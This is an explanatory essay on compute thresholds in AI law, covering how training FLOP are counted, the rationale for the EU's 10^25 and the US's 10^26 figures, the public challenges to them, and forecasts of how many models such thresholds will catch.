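# Public challenge to compute and capability forecasts in AI regulation

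## How compute and capability numbers enter AI law

Some AI laws reserve their heaviest duties for the most powerful models, which they identify by a number, usually an amount of computation. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model (one that can perform a wide range of tasks) poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which is no longer in force, attached reporting duties to models above 10^26 operations. California's law uses the same threshold to define a frontier model.

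Most risks rise continuously, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out, while a threshold splits models into two groups. Any figure is therefore a compromise between what legislators care about and what can be measured. Choosing a threshold such as 10^25 operations also requires a view of how fast training runs will grow, how quickly developers will learn to get the same ability from less computation, and what models of a given size will be able to do. Companies, researchers and civil society groups can dispute those views, but their success depends a good deal on whether the reasoning is public and whether anyone has to reply.

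### Counting operations

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. It is easy to confuse with chip speed, which manufacturers quote in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. A developer would need some 53,000 A100s running for a week at full theoretical speed to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

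For most language models nobody needs to watch the chips, because a rule of thumb gives the total from two figures:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derives the factor of six. When a token passes forward through the network, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many, or 4N, bringing the total to about 6N operations per token.

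The rule leaves out the work of relating each token to the others in the text. By the same paper's count, that work equals n/(12d) of the 2N, where n is the number of tokens the model reads at once and d is the width of its internal representation. It is negligible when d is much larger than n/12. The European Commission (2025) adopted the formula in the annex to its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, and restricted it to some "dense large" models. But its footnote on what counts as large compares n/12 with the number of parameters instead of the width. A model that reads 128,000 tokens at once would then count as large if it had well over 11,000 parameters, a condition that excludes no language model of the last several years. This looks like a transcription error, and probably a harmless one, but outside readers can catch it only because the Commission published its method.

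Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a useful example because *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives both inputs, 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens.

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same total. The model is nearly four times over the EU line and well short of 10^26.

The other common method estimates compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and their utilisation, which is the share of peak speed they achieved. The Commission's annex uses the example of a model whose documentation reports 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and a utilisation of 50%, the total is 6.5 × 10^23 operations. The 50% is an assumption, and at 35% the total would be about 4.6 × 10^23.

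### Why legislators count operations

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or presumption applies. A capability threshold instead uses a level of ability, which someone has to measure or judge. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) discuss a third option, a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, such as the US aviation standard that failures that would prevent a safe landing should not occur more than once in a billion flight-hours. They think risk is the right quantity to use in principle, but that estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to settle decisions.

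The AI Act uses a capability test to define its systemic-risk category, which covers models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Reaching 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model belongs in the category. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider whose model reaches this threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue in the notification that the model lacks such abilities. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

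The case for counting operations anyway is mostly about timing and cost. Developers plan large training runs carefully and can estimate the compute before they start, whereas a capability test needs a model to test. A compute threshold can therefore trigger an audit before training begins, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends. Heim and Koessler add that a company could make a model do badly on a test while keeping its abilities, but that using less compute with the same training methods would weaken the model. A cloud provider can also confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design. A compute threshold also spares small developers, because runs large enough to reach it are expensive. At 2024 prices, and assuming a rental rate they admit is optimistic, Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^25 run costs about $7 million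 and a 10^26 run about $70 million, before staff and experiments.

A rule based on the number of computing operations helps only if compute is related to ability. The evidence for this relationship comes from scaling laws, regularities in how models improve with size. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, falls as a power of compute when developers use that compute well, with an exponent of about 0.05. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, an 11% drop. The pattern held across eight orders of magnitude, and such a rule relies on that consistency.

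### What a fixed number takes for granted

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies three assumptions behind the EU threshold: that someone can reliably measure or report training compute, that the threshold separates riskier systems from less risky ones, and that it will keep doing so as the field advances. The third combines claims that quite different evidence would refute. Separating them gives five assumptions in all: compute tracks risk, the frontier grows at a known rate, algorithmic efficiency improves slowly enough, post-training and inference matter little, and developers all count compute the same way.

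Compute is only indirectly related to risk. Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, describe three correlations, from compute to loss, from loss to capability and from capability to risk, and call the result "a very crude proxy". Larger models did worse than smaller ones on some tasks. Risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself, which a count of operations does not measure. The assumption that compute tracks risk would fail if models well below a threshold showed dangerous abilities in tests, or if many models above it proved harmless. Specialised biology models already cast doubt on the assumption. They generally need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, and the Executive Order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Commenters on the US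 threshold disagreed about whether the proxy is good enough for law at all.

A fixed threshold also rests on an assumption about how fast the largest training runs grow. Heim and Koessler put growth since 2010 at about fourfold a year, a doubling every six months, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* uses the same doubling time. At that rate, the largest runs grow from 10^25 to 10^26 in about 20 months, and a threshold that once covered only the leading developers begins to cover the firms behind them. In July 2024 Heim and Koessler knew of one model on the EU market, Inflection-2, whose developer had officially reported more than 10^25, plus a few that others had estimated to be above it. Dated training totals that showed a different growth rate would refute the assumption. Slower growth would keep the threshold selective for longer than legislators expected, and faster growth for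 less time.

Algorithmic efficiency concerns how much compute a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. Suppose, for illustration, that this amount halves every year. Three years after legislators set a threshold of 10^25, a developer could reach the same ability with 1.25 × 10^24, far below the threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper in favour of a mechanism for pausing AI development, predicts that such gains will soon make any fixed threshold outdated. Heim and Koessler expect a more gradual shift, and they point out that the remedy is not obvious. Lowering the threshold would keep it at the same level of ability, but the rules would then also cover start-ups and university groups, which is a reason to raise it. The telling evidence that a threshold is outdated would be a model trained with far less compute that matches, on the same tests,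 the models legislators had in mind when they set it.

Post-training is what a developer does to a model after the main training run, such as fine-tuning it on examples of good answers. Inference is the running of the finished model. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of the main run's compute, while post-training techniques could improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. They concluded that regulators should count only the main run, and could lower the threshold to leave a margin for later gains. The AI Act does count fine-tuning, but only by the compute it uses. Fine-tuning that uses 1% of the main run's compute therefore adds 1% to the total, even if it improves the model as much as a run five times as large would. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing threshold regimes and finds none that attaches a duty to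 inference. Post-training budgets on the scale of the main run would undermine the assumption that the main run's compute is a good guide to a model's ability. So would a model that crosses a capability threshold only when its operator lets it compute for longer on each question. The second problem seems more serious, because changing how training compute is counted could not fix it.

Developers have to count training compute the same way, or a legal threshold will apply differently to different firms. Counts can diverge widely for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. *UberWeb* (2026) lists Trinity Large as having 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and 17 trillion training tokens. Counting only the active parameters gives 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, far below the EU threshold of 10^25, while counting all of them gives 4.1 × 10^25, about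 four times the threshold. The active count is the right one because it reflects the operations the chips perform. The Commission limits its short formula to dense models, but it defines the parameter term as the total number, so a reader who misses that limit could overestimate Trinity Large's compute by a factor of thirty.

Other differences come from choices about what to include:

- The Commission wants providers to count the compute that generated non-public synthetic data, down to the samples they threw away.
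- It lets them leave out model evaluations, failed experiments and auxiliary models such as reward models.
- It also lets them leave out the training of a parent model in distillation, the technique of using a large model to train a smaller one. Harned, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, had described this as a possible way round the EU line: a company trains the large model, never markets it in Europe, and sells only the small one there. He doubted that it would work, since the Act allows other grounds for classification.

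Providers need to estimate training compute only to within 30%, in their best judgement, so the true figure behind a reported 0.8 × 10^25 could be just over the threshold. Heim and Koessler did not consider the exact estimation method critical because compute grows so fast, and at fourfold a year a 30% discrepancy equals only about ten weeks of growth. That is a fair point about a trend, but it is much weaker for a single firm whose duties depend on which side of the threshold one model falls. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission's Joint Research Centre published in 2025, calls for standardised methods. Two competent estimates of the same training run that fell on opposite sides of the threshold would refute the assumption that the method is not critical, but outsiders can seldom produce such estimates. Developers report their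 own totals, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no independent technical check on them in any of the three jurisdictions it examined.

### Thresholds, forecasts and measurements

Disputes over these numbers often confuse decisions, measurements and forecasts. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is a decision. The figure of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B is a measurement, or strictly an estimate from a formula, of the compute used to train it. The claim that training compute will keep growing fourfold a year is a forecast.

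A legal threshold is a rule, so critics can't prove it false, but they can argue that it is badly placed, out of date or beyond the powers of the body that set it. Better data can weaken the case for a threshold but doesn't change it automatically, so critics have to persuade whoever has the power to change it. In the EU that is the Commission, which has a duty to adjust the 10^25 figure when technological developments make it necessary.

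A measurement can already be wrong when it is published, and people can challenge it by measuring again. Recalculating training compute requires either the numbers of parameters and training tokens or the hardware records. Capability scores are also measurements, but they are more easily skewed. Heim and Koessler note that slight changes in the wording of a question can alter a model's results considerably, and that companies may choose which tests to run.

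Nobody can check a forecast against the outcome until its date arrives. Until then, critics have to challenge its inputs, such as the data series, the growth rate or the assumption that the past trend will continue. To do that, they need to see how the forecaster reached the result as well as the result itself. After the date, anyone can score the forecast if the forecaster specified precisely enough what would happen and when.

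A provider must notify the Commission once it knows that its model will cross the 10^25 threshold. This can be well before training ends, so the duty can depend on the provider's own forecast. A provider can contest its classification without disputing the threshold or the compute count, by presenting evidence about what the model can do. If the Commission agrees, that model leaves the category, but the threshold stays the same for all other models.

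### Five questions about a challenge

The fate of a challenge depends on procedure as well as evidence, and five questions bring out the differences from case to case.

1. What did the deciding body publish? A bare number gives critics little to work with. A number with its data, formula and margin of error lets them find the step they disagree with.
2. Who could object? Under the AI Act a provider can contest the classification of its own model, and a scientific panel can alert the Commission to a model that may pose systemic risk. Researchers and civil society organisations can comment on the Commission's guidelines when it opens a consultation.
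3. What evidence could they use? The Commission's annex withholds the names of the eight models in its sample calculations. Yet one of them, with 1.7 billion parameters and 36 trillion tokens, has exactly the figures that *UberWeb* lists for the openly released Qwen3-1.7B. When a developer publishes neither figure, an outsider has nothing to match.
4. Who had to answer? The Commission must accept or reject a provider's arguments about its own model. In the US procedure of notice and comment, an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments from the public and has to answer the significant ones. A critical blog post obliges nobody to reply.
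5. What changed? The number may move, or the method of counting, or only the explanation. A revision that comes after a criticism need not have come from it, so the case for influence is strongest where the deciding body cites the objection or changes the very step that critics had attacked.

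## The US threshold of 10^26 operations and the comments on it

Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 introduced 10^26 operations into American policy as an interim threshold. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to define the technical conditions under which developers would have to report their models to the government. Until those were defined, the order applied its own conditions, among them training with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Counting integer operations prevents developers from avoiding the rule by training in an integer format. The order gives no reason for the figure.

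Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) report in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that no known model had crossed the US threshold of 10^26 operations by the end of December 2024, while about 20 appeared to have crossed the EU's threshold of 10^25.

### From stopgap to export control

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs US export controls, surveyed the companies concerned in January 2024. It published its proposed reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September, more than ten months after the order. Each quarter, companies would have had to report any training run above 10^26 operations that they had carried out or planned for the next six months. The Bureau would then have sent them questions about security, model ownership and safety test results, and given them 30 days to answer.

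The Bureau took the 10^26 threshold from the order and invited comments on it, without explaining the basis for it. The order also required reports on large computing clusters, which it defined partly by a networking speed of 100 gigabits per second. The proposal raised this to 300 without giving a reason, but kept the order's other condition for clusters, a peak speed of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days, so the two figures are at least consistent with each other.

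The proposal's only data relevant to the 10^26 threshold are in its analysis of the effects on small businesses. There the Bureau cited a count of large models compiled by the research group Epoch AI to show that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", and estimated that between zero and 15 companies would have to report. These figures are evidence that the rule would cost little, but they don't explain why a model becomes worth reporting at 10^26 operations rather than at a third or three times that number.

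The Bureau of Industry and Security gave its reasons four months later in an export rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule, published on 15 January, restricted exports of advanced chips and, for the first time, of model weights, the parameters a model learns in training. A company would need a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations (a model is closed if its developer keeps the weights private). Officials would refuse the licence by default, except for the United States and 18 partners such as Japan and Germany.

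The Bureau made three arguments for the figure:

- Compute is a "reasonable proxy" for performance. It attributed this to evidence compiled by leading AI researchers, but named no study.
- Controls below 10^26 would be futile, because such models were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers.
- Technical experts across the government agreed that the next generation of models, which it equated with 10^26 operations, would significantly lower the barriers to activities that threaten national security.

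The futility argument is easy to check, and it supports setting some minimum for the threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, was free for anyone to download, so a control below that level would have achieved little. But the same argument would have allowed a threshold of 5 × 10^25 or 2 × 10^26. Only the experts' forecast that the next generation would be more dangerous supports 10^26 in particular. The Bureau published neither the experts' evidence nor the tests that would show the greater danger, so nobody could check the forecast in advance, and it would be hard to score afterwards.

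The Bureau's own statements weaken the case for using compute as a proxy for capability. It wrote that compute correlates with performance "given a fixed model architecture", but developers change their architectures. On the next page, it explained that closed-model developers had got more capability from the same compute through proprietary algorithmic advances. If so, two models on the same side of the threshold can differ considerably in capability.

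None of the three documents contains a calculation that arrives at 10^26. The threshold is a round number just above the training compute of the largest models at the time, and the only official support for it was an expert judgement that outsiders couldn't examine.

### A limit that open-weight models could raise

The Framework exempted open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. This left an obvious problem, since there is little point in guarding a closed model when an equally good one is free. The Bureau therefore let the limit rise with the best open model. A closed model needed no licence if its training took fewer operations than it would take to train a model as capable as the most advanced published one. In effect:

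limit = the larger of 10^26 and C

where C is the compute needed to match the best open-weight model. If someone published a model as capable as closed models trained on 3 × 10^26 operations, the limit would rise to 3 × 10^26. Nothing in the exemption required the open model to be American, so a Chinese company could have loosened US export controls by releasing a good enough model.

This turns a compute threshold partly into a capability threshold. To find C, somebody has to decide which open model is the most advanced and which closed models match it. The rule refers to "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks", but its preamble doesn't name them. Exporters could classify their own models, using the Bureau's guidance or a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. But the compute needed to reach a given ability depends on who trains the model. The Bureau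 says a closed developer might need less than an open one, so the same open model could imply two different limits.

The limit also could not fall below 10^26 operations, so it would not cover a model trained on 10^25 even if better methods made that model dangerous.

Another exemption covered companies that train an open model further. The preamble allows additional training of up to 2 × 10^25 operations or 25% of a reference amount, whichever is higher. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* gives the limit as 2.5 × 10^25, a quarter of 10^26. The difference would have mattered to a company that had used 2.2 × 10^25 operations.

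Readers can learn more about how the Framework's chip limits were set, though only indirectly. The Framework capped the computing power that an approved company from outside the partner countries could install in any one country, and the caps rose on a published schedule. The Bureau derived them from an "extensive analysis" of the clusters needed to train the largest models and of how fast those clusters would grow, and set them about a year behind the frontier. The preamble doesn't include the analysis, but a reader can recover much of the forecast. The caps are measured in total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100, at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, scores about 15,800.

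| Quarter | Cap (total processing performance) | Roughly, in H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 1,899 million | 120,000 |
| 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

The caps equal round numbers of H100s, so officials presumably set them by counting H100s. They expected the leading clusters to triple in a year and then grow about 2.7-fold. Critics could have compared those rates with data on actual clusters, but they could not have seen why officials chose them.

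The schedule is also hard to reconcile with the limit on weights. At 40% utilisation, 40,000 H100s pass 10^26 operations in about 73 days, so a cluster that the Bureau placed a year behind the frontier could already train a model above the threshold. The Bureau published a growth path for chips, but for model weights it set a fixed floor that rises only if someone releases another good open model.

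### How notice and comment works

An American agency that wants to make a binding rule usually has to follow the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946.

1. The agency publishes the proposed rule in the Federal Register, with the legal authority for it.
2. Anyone may file written comments before the deadline. A commenter need not be affected by the rule, and can submit data as well as opinions.
3. The agency has to consider what it receives. Courts have added that it must answer the significant comments, meaning those that would call for a change if they were right.
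4. It publishes the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose, normally at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. The answers to comments appear here.
5. People harmed by the rule can sue, and a court can strike it down as arbitrary if the agency ignored a serious objection.

The procedure would be of little use to a technical critic if an agency could withhold its data. In *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a federal appeals court in Washington reviewed limits on dust from new cement plants. The Environmental Protection Agency had based the limits partly on tests at existing plants, but manufacturers got the details of those tests only after it had adopted the limits. The court sent the rule back and held that an agency may not base a rule on data that, to a critical degree, only the agency knows. Judges have since read the decision as requiring agencies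 to disclose the technical basis of a rule in time for public comment. This duty comes from the courts, and Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on the same court, argued in 2008 that the text of the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't support it.

If the Bureau had finalised its reporting rule, an opponent could have used this argument against the 10^26 figure. The Bureau would probably have answered that the President set the number. The President isn't an agency under the Act, so an executive order needs no proposal, comments or published data. That would have been only a partial defence, because the order told the Department to set technical conditions itself, and keeping the figure was also a decision.

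Most of this does not apply to export controls. Section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts them from the requirements for a proposal, public participation and a delay before rules take effect, and also from the chapter of the Administrative Procedure Act under which people normally sue. The Bureau relied on the exemption to issue the Framework as an interim final rule, which takes legal effect before the agency collects comments. The Bureau "strongly encouraged" comments and allowed four months for them, but it had no duty to show its cluster analysis or to answer anyone who questioned the analysis. The Framework is the only one of the three documents that gives reasons for 10^26.

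### Comments without an answer

In November 2024, AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the reporting rule as unfinalised. On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, including the instruction that the rule was meant to carry out. An agency answers comments when it publishes the final rule, so people who had objected to the threshold by the October deadline received no reply from the Bureau.

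The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) had 67 comments on its docket when the comment period on the Framework closed in May, but the decision had already been made. On 12 May, three days before exporters had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the Framework. The official in charge of the Bureau told his staff not to enforce it, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The Department's stated reasons, which Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes, were that the Framework was "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and likely to hold back American innovation. These complaints are about the burden of the whole scheme and would apply equally if the threshold were 10^27.

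The announcement did not repeal the Framework, however. Congress's auditor, GAO, looked into the matter after a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren and found in 2026 that the announcement was not a final action. Commerce told GAO that it had only begun the process, and that the Framework would remain in the Code of Federal Regulations until it was complete. On 26 February 2026 the Bureau sent the White House a final rule to rescind parts of the Framework. It withdrew that rule about two weeks later, as Chemical Facility Security News reported in *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

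Miller & Chevalier's mid-year review (2026) described the Framework as neither formally rescinded nor enforced. Pillsbury, another law firm, advises exporters to assess their exposure, since the government has five years to bring a case and a later administration might take a different view. The 10^26 limit on exporting weights thus remained formally in place, and the Bureau had published no final rule defending or abandoning it.

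### Compute as a proxy for risk

Much of the argument about the figure took place in research papers, which no agency has to answer. Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made the broadest attack in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly, and that policymakers overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. She also pointed out that many techniques greatly improve a model without adding to the count of training operations. She concluded that the existing thresholds were short-sighted and likely to fail.

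Heim and Koessler replied that she had misjudged what the thresholds are for. They want regulators to use compute only as an initial filter, to choose which models to look at and to make companies study the risks of those models. A company's further obligations would then depend on tests of what its model can do. Heim and Koessler would allow precautions based on compute alone only if regulators could lift them once they proved unnecessary.

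Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell offered a related defence in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), arguing that an imperfect proxy is good enough when it triggers only light duties. If crossing a threshold only means reporting to the government, a company whose harmless model is caught by mistake just has some extra paperwork. The Bureau expected its reporting rule to take 5,000 hours a year across all the companies covered, a trivial burden compared with the cost of a 10^26-operation training run.

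These defences fit the executive order and the reporting rule well, but not the Framework, which used the same number to decide whether a company could send its model abroad at all. A presumption of denial is a heavy restriction, and a developer could not avoid it by showing that a particular model above the threshold was harmless, only by showing that an open model was just as capable. By Heim and Koessler's own account, compute alone should not generally decide such a question.

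A compute threshold can miss dangerous models even if it requires little paperwork. Those models may get no further review, while harmless models above the threshold get a second look. The developments of 2025 and 2026 mostly relate to this kind of error.

Heim and Koessler left post-training out of the count largely because it was so small, about 14% of the main run even in the largest ordinary case they knew. That premise has not survived the growth of reasoning training, in which a developer uses reinforcement learning to reward a model for working through problems to a correct answer. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it described the model's reinforcement learning as "at pretraining scale". Regulators can fix this by counting the extra training, and the American drafts had partly done so. The executive order left the treatment of fine-tuning unclear, as Pistillo and Villalobos complained,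 and they proposed counting it once it exceeded 15% of the original training. The Framework counted all later training. The reporting rule also defined training to include fine-tuning, but it applied the duty to "any AI model training run" above 10^26 operations. A company that trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and added 2 × 10^25 in a separate run could have argued that it had nothing to report.

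Counting training operations more carefully doesn't solve the problem of distillation, which uses an existing model to train a new one. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation can cut the compute needed by up to about a factor of ten. A student model trained with 10^25 operations might then match a model trained with 10^26 operations without distillation. They admit that such estimates come from experiments designed for other purposes.

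The Chinese company DeepSeek provided a more direct test in January 2025. Its reasoning model R1 builds on DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the American threshold. R1 nevertheless scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, against 79.2% for OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter model to reason in two ways, and it scored 47.0% on the same competition with direct reinforcement learning and 72.6% with training on R1's outputs. These results show that a model far below the threshold could equal one of the best reasoning models of the day in at least one field. They don't prove that the threshold missed a threat, because skill at competition mathematics isn't a dangerous capability.

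Inference compute can also substitute for training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute than is normally efficient can substitute for about 100 times more training compute. A model trained with 10^24 operations could then, within limits, perform like one trained with 10^26. For mathematics and coding, they think a developer could reduce training compute even further by using more inference compute. Running a model this way for millions of customers would be prohibitively expensive, so training compute is still some guide to what ordinary users can do. But someone looking for one software vulnerability needs only a few good answers and could wait for them.

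Users can also combine models that each fall below the threshold. Harned describes a system of six openly available models that pooled their answers and beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on a test of how well models follow instructions. It isn't clear whose training compute a regulator should count in such a case.

This evidence supports Hooker's view of how reliable the threshold is, but it does less to weaken the case for having one. A developer that uses 10^26 operations on a model is still making a very large investment in capability, and the government has good reason to want to know about it. But a regulator who receives no report can no longer assume that nobody has built a model worth examining.

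### The figure in state bills

Within months of the executive order, California legislators took up the 10^26 threshold in Senate Bill 1047, which was introduced in February 2024 and would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. Pistillo and Villalobos trace two attempts during drafting to keep the threshold from becoming outdated. The May 2024 version also covered any model expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained on 10^26 operations in 2024. As algorithms improved, this wording would have covered models trained with less compute.

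The final version dropped this clause and required instead that training also cost more than $100 million. Jack Clark of Anthropic had estimated, in figures that Harned cites, that a 10^26 run would cost $70 million to $100 million, so at first the two conditions roughly coincided. But as computing got cheaper, a run of that size would before long have cost well under $100 million and fallen outside the law, even though the model was as capable as before. The earlier draft, which also started from 10^26 operations, would have continued to cover a given level of ability as it became cheaper to reach.

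Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He wrote in his veto message that the key question was whether regulation should depend on cost and the number of computations or on a system's actual risks. This reopened the dispute over using compute as a proxy for risk, but California's 2025 statute uses 10^26 again.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also combined 10^26 operations with a cost of $100 million. It answered a known objection by also covering models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. A small model could then fall under the law because of the model it was distilled from. To apply that clause, a regulator would need to know which model that was, and could not determine this from the small model's own training compute.

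## Forecasts of how many models a compute threshold will catch

Anyone who enforces a compute threshold needs to know roughly how many models it will cover, now and in a few years. Two forecasts appeared in the spring of 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projects the number of models above several thresholds to the end of 2028. Kumar did the work as a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025), published five weeks later, runs to 2030 and has an interactive tool for exploring the results. Both forecasts take their historical data from the database of Epoch AI, whose count of large models the Bureau of Industry and Security had cited.

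Both conclude that a fixed threshold that catches a handful of models at first will catch scores or hundreds within a few years. They use different methods, and some of their assumptions affect the result much more than others.

### From total compute to a count of models

Kumar and Manning began with 296 models from 2017 to 2023 for which the database gives a training compute figure. They left out 2024 because the database lags new releases by some months.

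They then estimated how fast the computing power used for AI work of every kind would grow. Total training compute in the database had grown 6.3-fold a year. A forecast by Romeo Dean for the AI 2027 project gave a lower rate, about 3.4-fold, which he built up from growth in the number of chips (1.35), in their efficiency (1.65) and in the share of them that AI developers use (1.5). Kumar and Manning gave Dean's figure three times the weight of the historical one:

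0.75 × 3.4 + 0.25 × 6.3 ≈ 4.1

They admit this weighting is subjective. Their simulation also adds random noise to the growth rate, so growth is faster in some runs than in others.

Kumar and Manning estimated that in 2025 and 2026, 40% of this compute would go to training models that reach the public, falling to 30% in 2027 and 2028. Developers use the rest for serving customers, research experiments and other purposes. Dean had expected the training share to fall to 20% by the end of 2027, but Kumar and Manning thought this forecast took too aggressive a view of AI automation.

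The simulation next sets the size of the year's largest training run as a share of all the compute used to train released models. GPT-3 accounted for 46% of that compute in 2020, and Minerva, Google's largest model of 2022, accounted for 15%. The simulation draws the share at random from between 5% and 50%, favouring the lower end because Kumar and Manning expect more developers to compete at the largest scale.

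The remaining compute has to be divided among smaller models. In the historical data the division follows a simple formula:

A(m) = m^k

Here m is a model's compute as a fraction of the largest run, and A(m) is the share of the year's training compute that goes to models of that size or smaller. The exponent k has stayed between about 0.9 and 1.1. If k is 1, models with less than a tenth of the largest run's compute together use a tenth of the year's total. The simulation adds randomly chosen models to each size band until they use up the band's compute, then counts the models above each threshold. The medians and 90% intervals below come from a thousand repetitions.

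| End of year | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The counts are cumulative, and they accelerate because the largest run grows each year. When k is close to 1, each tenfold band of sizes gets ten times as much compute as the band below it, but its models are also ten times as large. Every band therefore holds about the same number of models, around 15 a year in this forecast. At 4.1-fold annual growth, the largest run climbs about 0.6 of a band each year, so the number of new models above any fixed threshold should rise by about nine each year. The medians in the table imply 32 new models above 10^25 in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028, a rise of eight a year.

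Kumar and Manning also counted the models that a threshold would catch if it moved with the frontier. With the threshold at a tenth of the largest run to date, the median is 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. They suggest that regulators may find this stability attractive, but it comes almost entirely from their assumptions. Growth in total compute raises the largest run and the smaller runs in proportion, so it barely changes the count, and the simulation draws the largest run's share of compute from the same range every year. In their worked example, about 56 models fall in the top band if the largest run takes 5% of the year's training compute, but only about five do if it takes 50%. The actual number of new models within a factor of ten of the frontier was 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. The forecast's 90% intervals, which run from 6 or 7 up to as many as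 35, are a better guide to a regulator's workload than the median.

These figures differ from the number of models a law would regulate. A model available only in China would fall outside the EU and American rules, and Kumar and Manning think it is unclear whether image and video generators count as general-purpose models under the AI Act. But the forecast leaves out companies that modify someone else's model, and these companies may acquire duties of their own.

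### Epoch AI's scenarios

Epoch AI projected the number of models directly instead of deriving it from a compute budget. Three of its six inputs determine the size of the largest training run: the cost of the computing cluster, its chips' performance per dollar, and the length of the run. The other three are the number of notable models published each year, the number whose training compute is within a factor of ten of the largest run's, and the historical spread of compute across all models. A model counts as notable if it is highly cited, widely used, expensive to train, historically significant, or the best of its day on a recognised test.

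The forecast has three scenarios. The median scenario continues past trends, with the largest training run growing 4.6-fold a year. In the conservative scenario, investment levels off once developers finish the clusters already under construction. In the aggressive scenario, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy.

| By 2030 | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
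| New notable models a year | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| New models within a factor of ten of the largest | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total models above 10^26 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

Epoch AI checked how much electricity the first version of these scenarios would need and found the totals for 2030 too high. It therefore cut the cost of the cluster in the median scenario from about $300 billion to $200 billion, and in the aggressive scenario from about $2 trillion to $1 trillion. It also asked 13 of its staff for their own forecasts, and the scenarios it chose roughly match the average of those forecasts.

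Each scenario's 80% interval covers uncertainty about chip performance per dollar, the length of training runs and the spread of compute, but not about the three inputs that distinguish the scenarios. The gap between 61 and 528 models is therefore a separate and much larger uncertainty.

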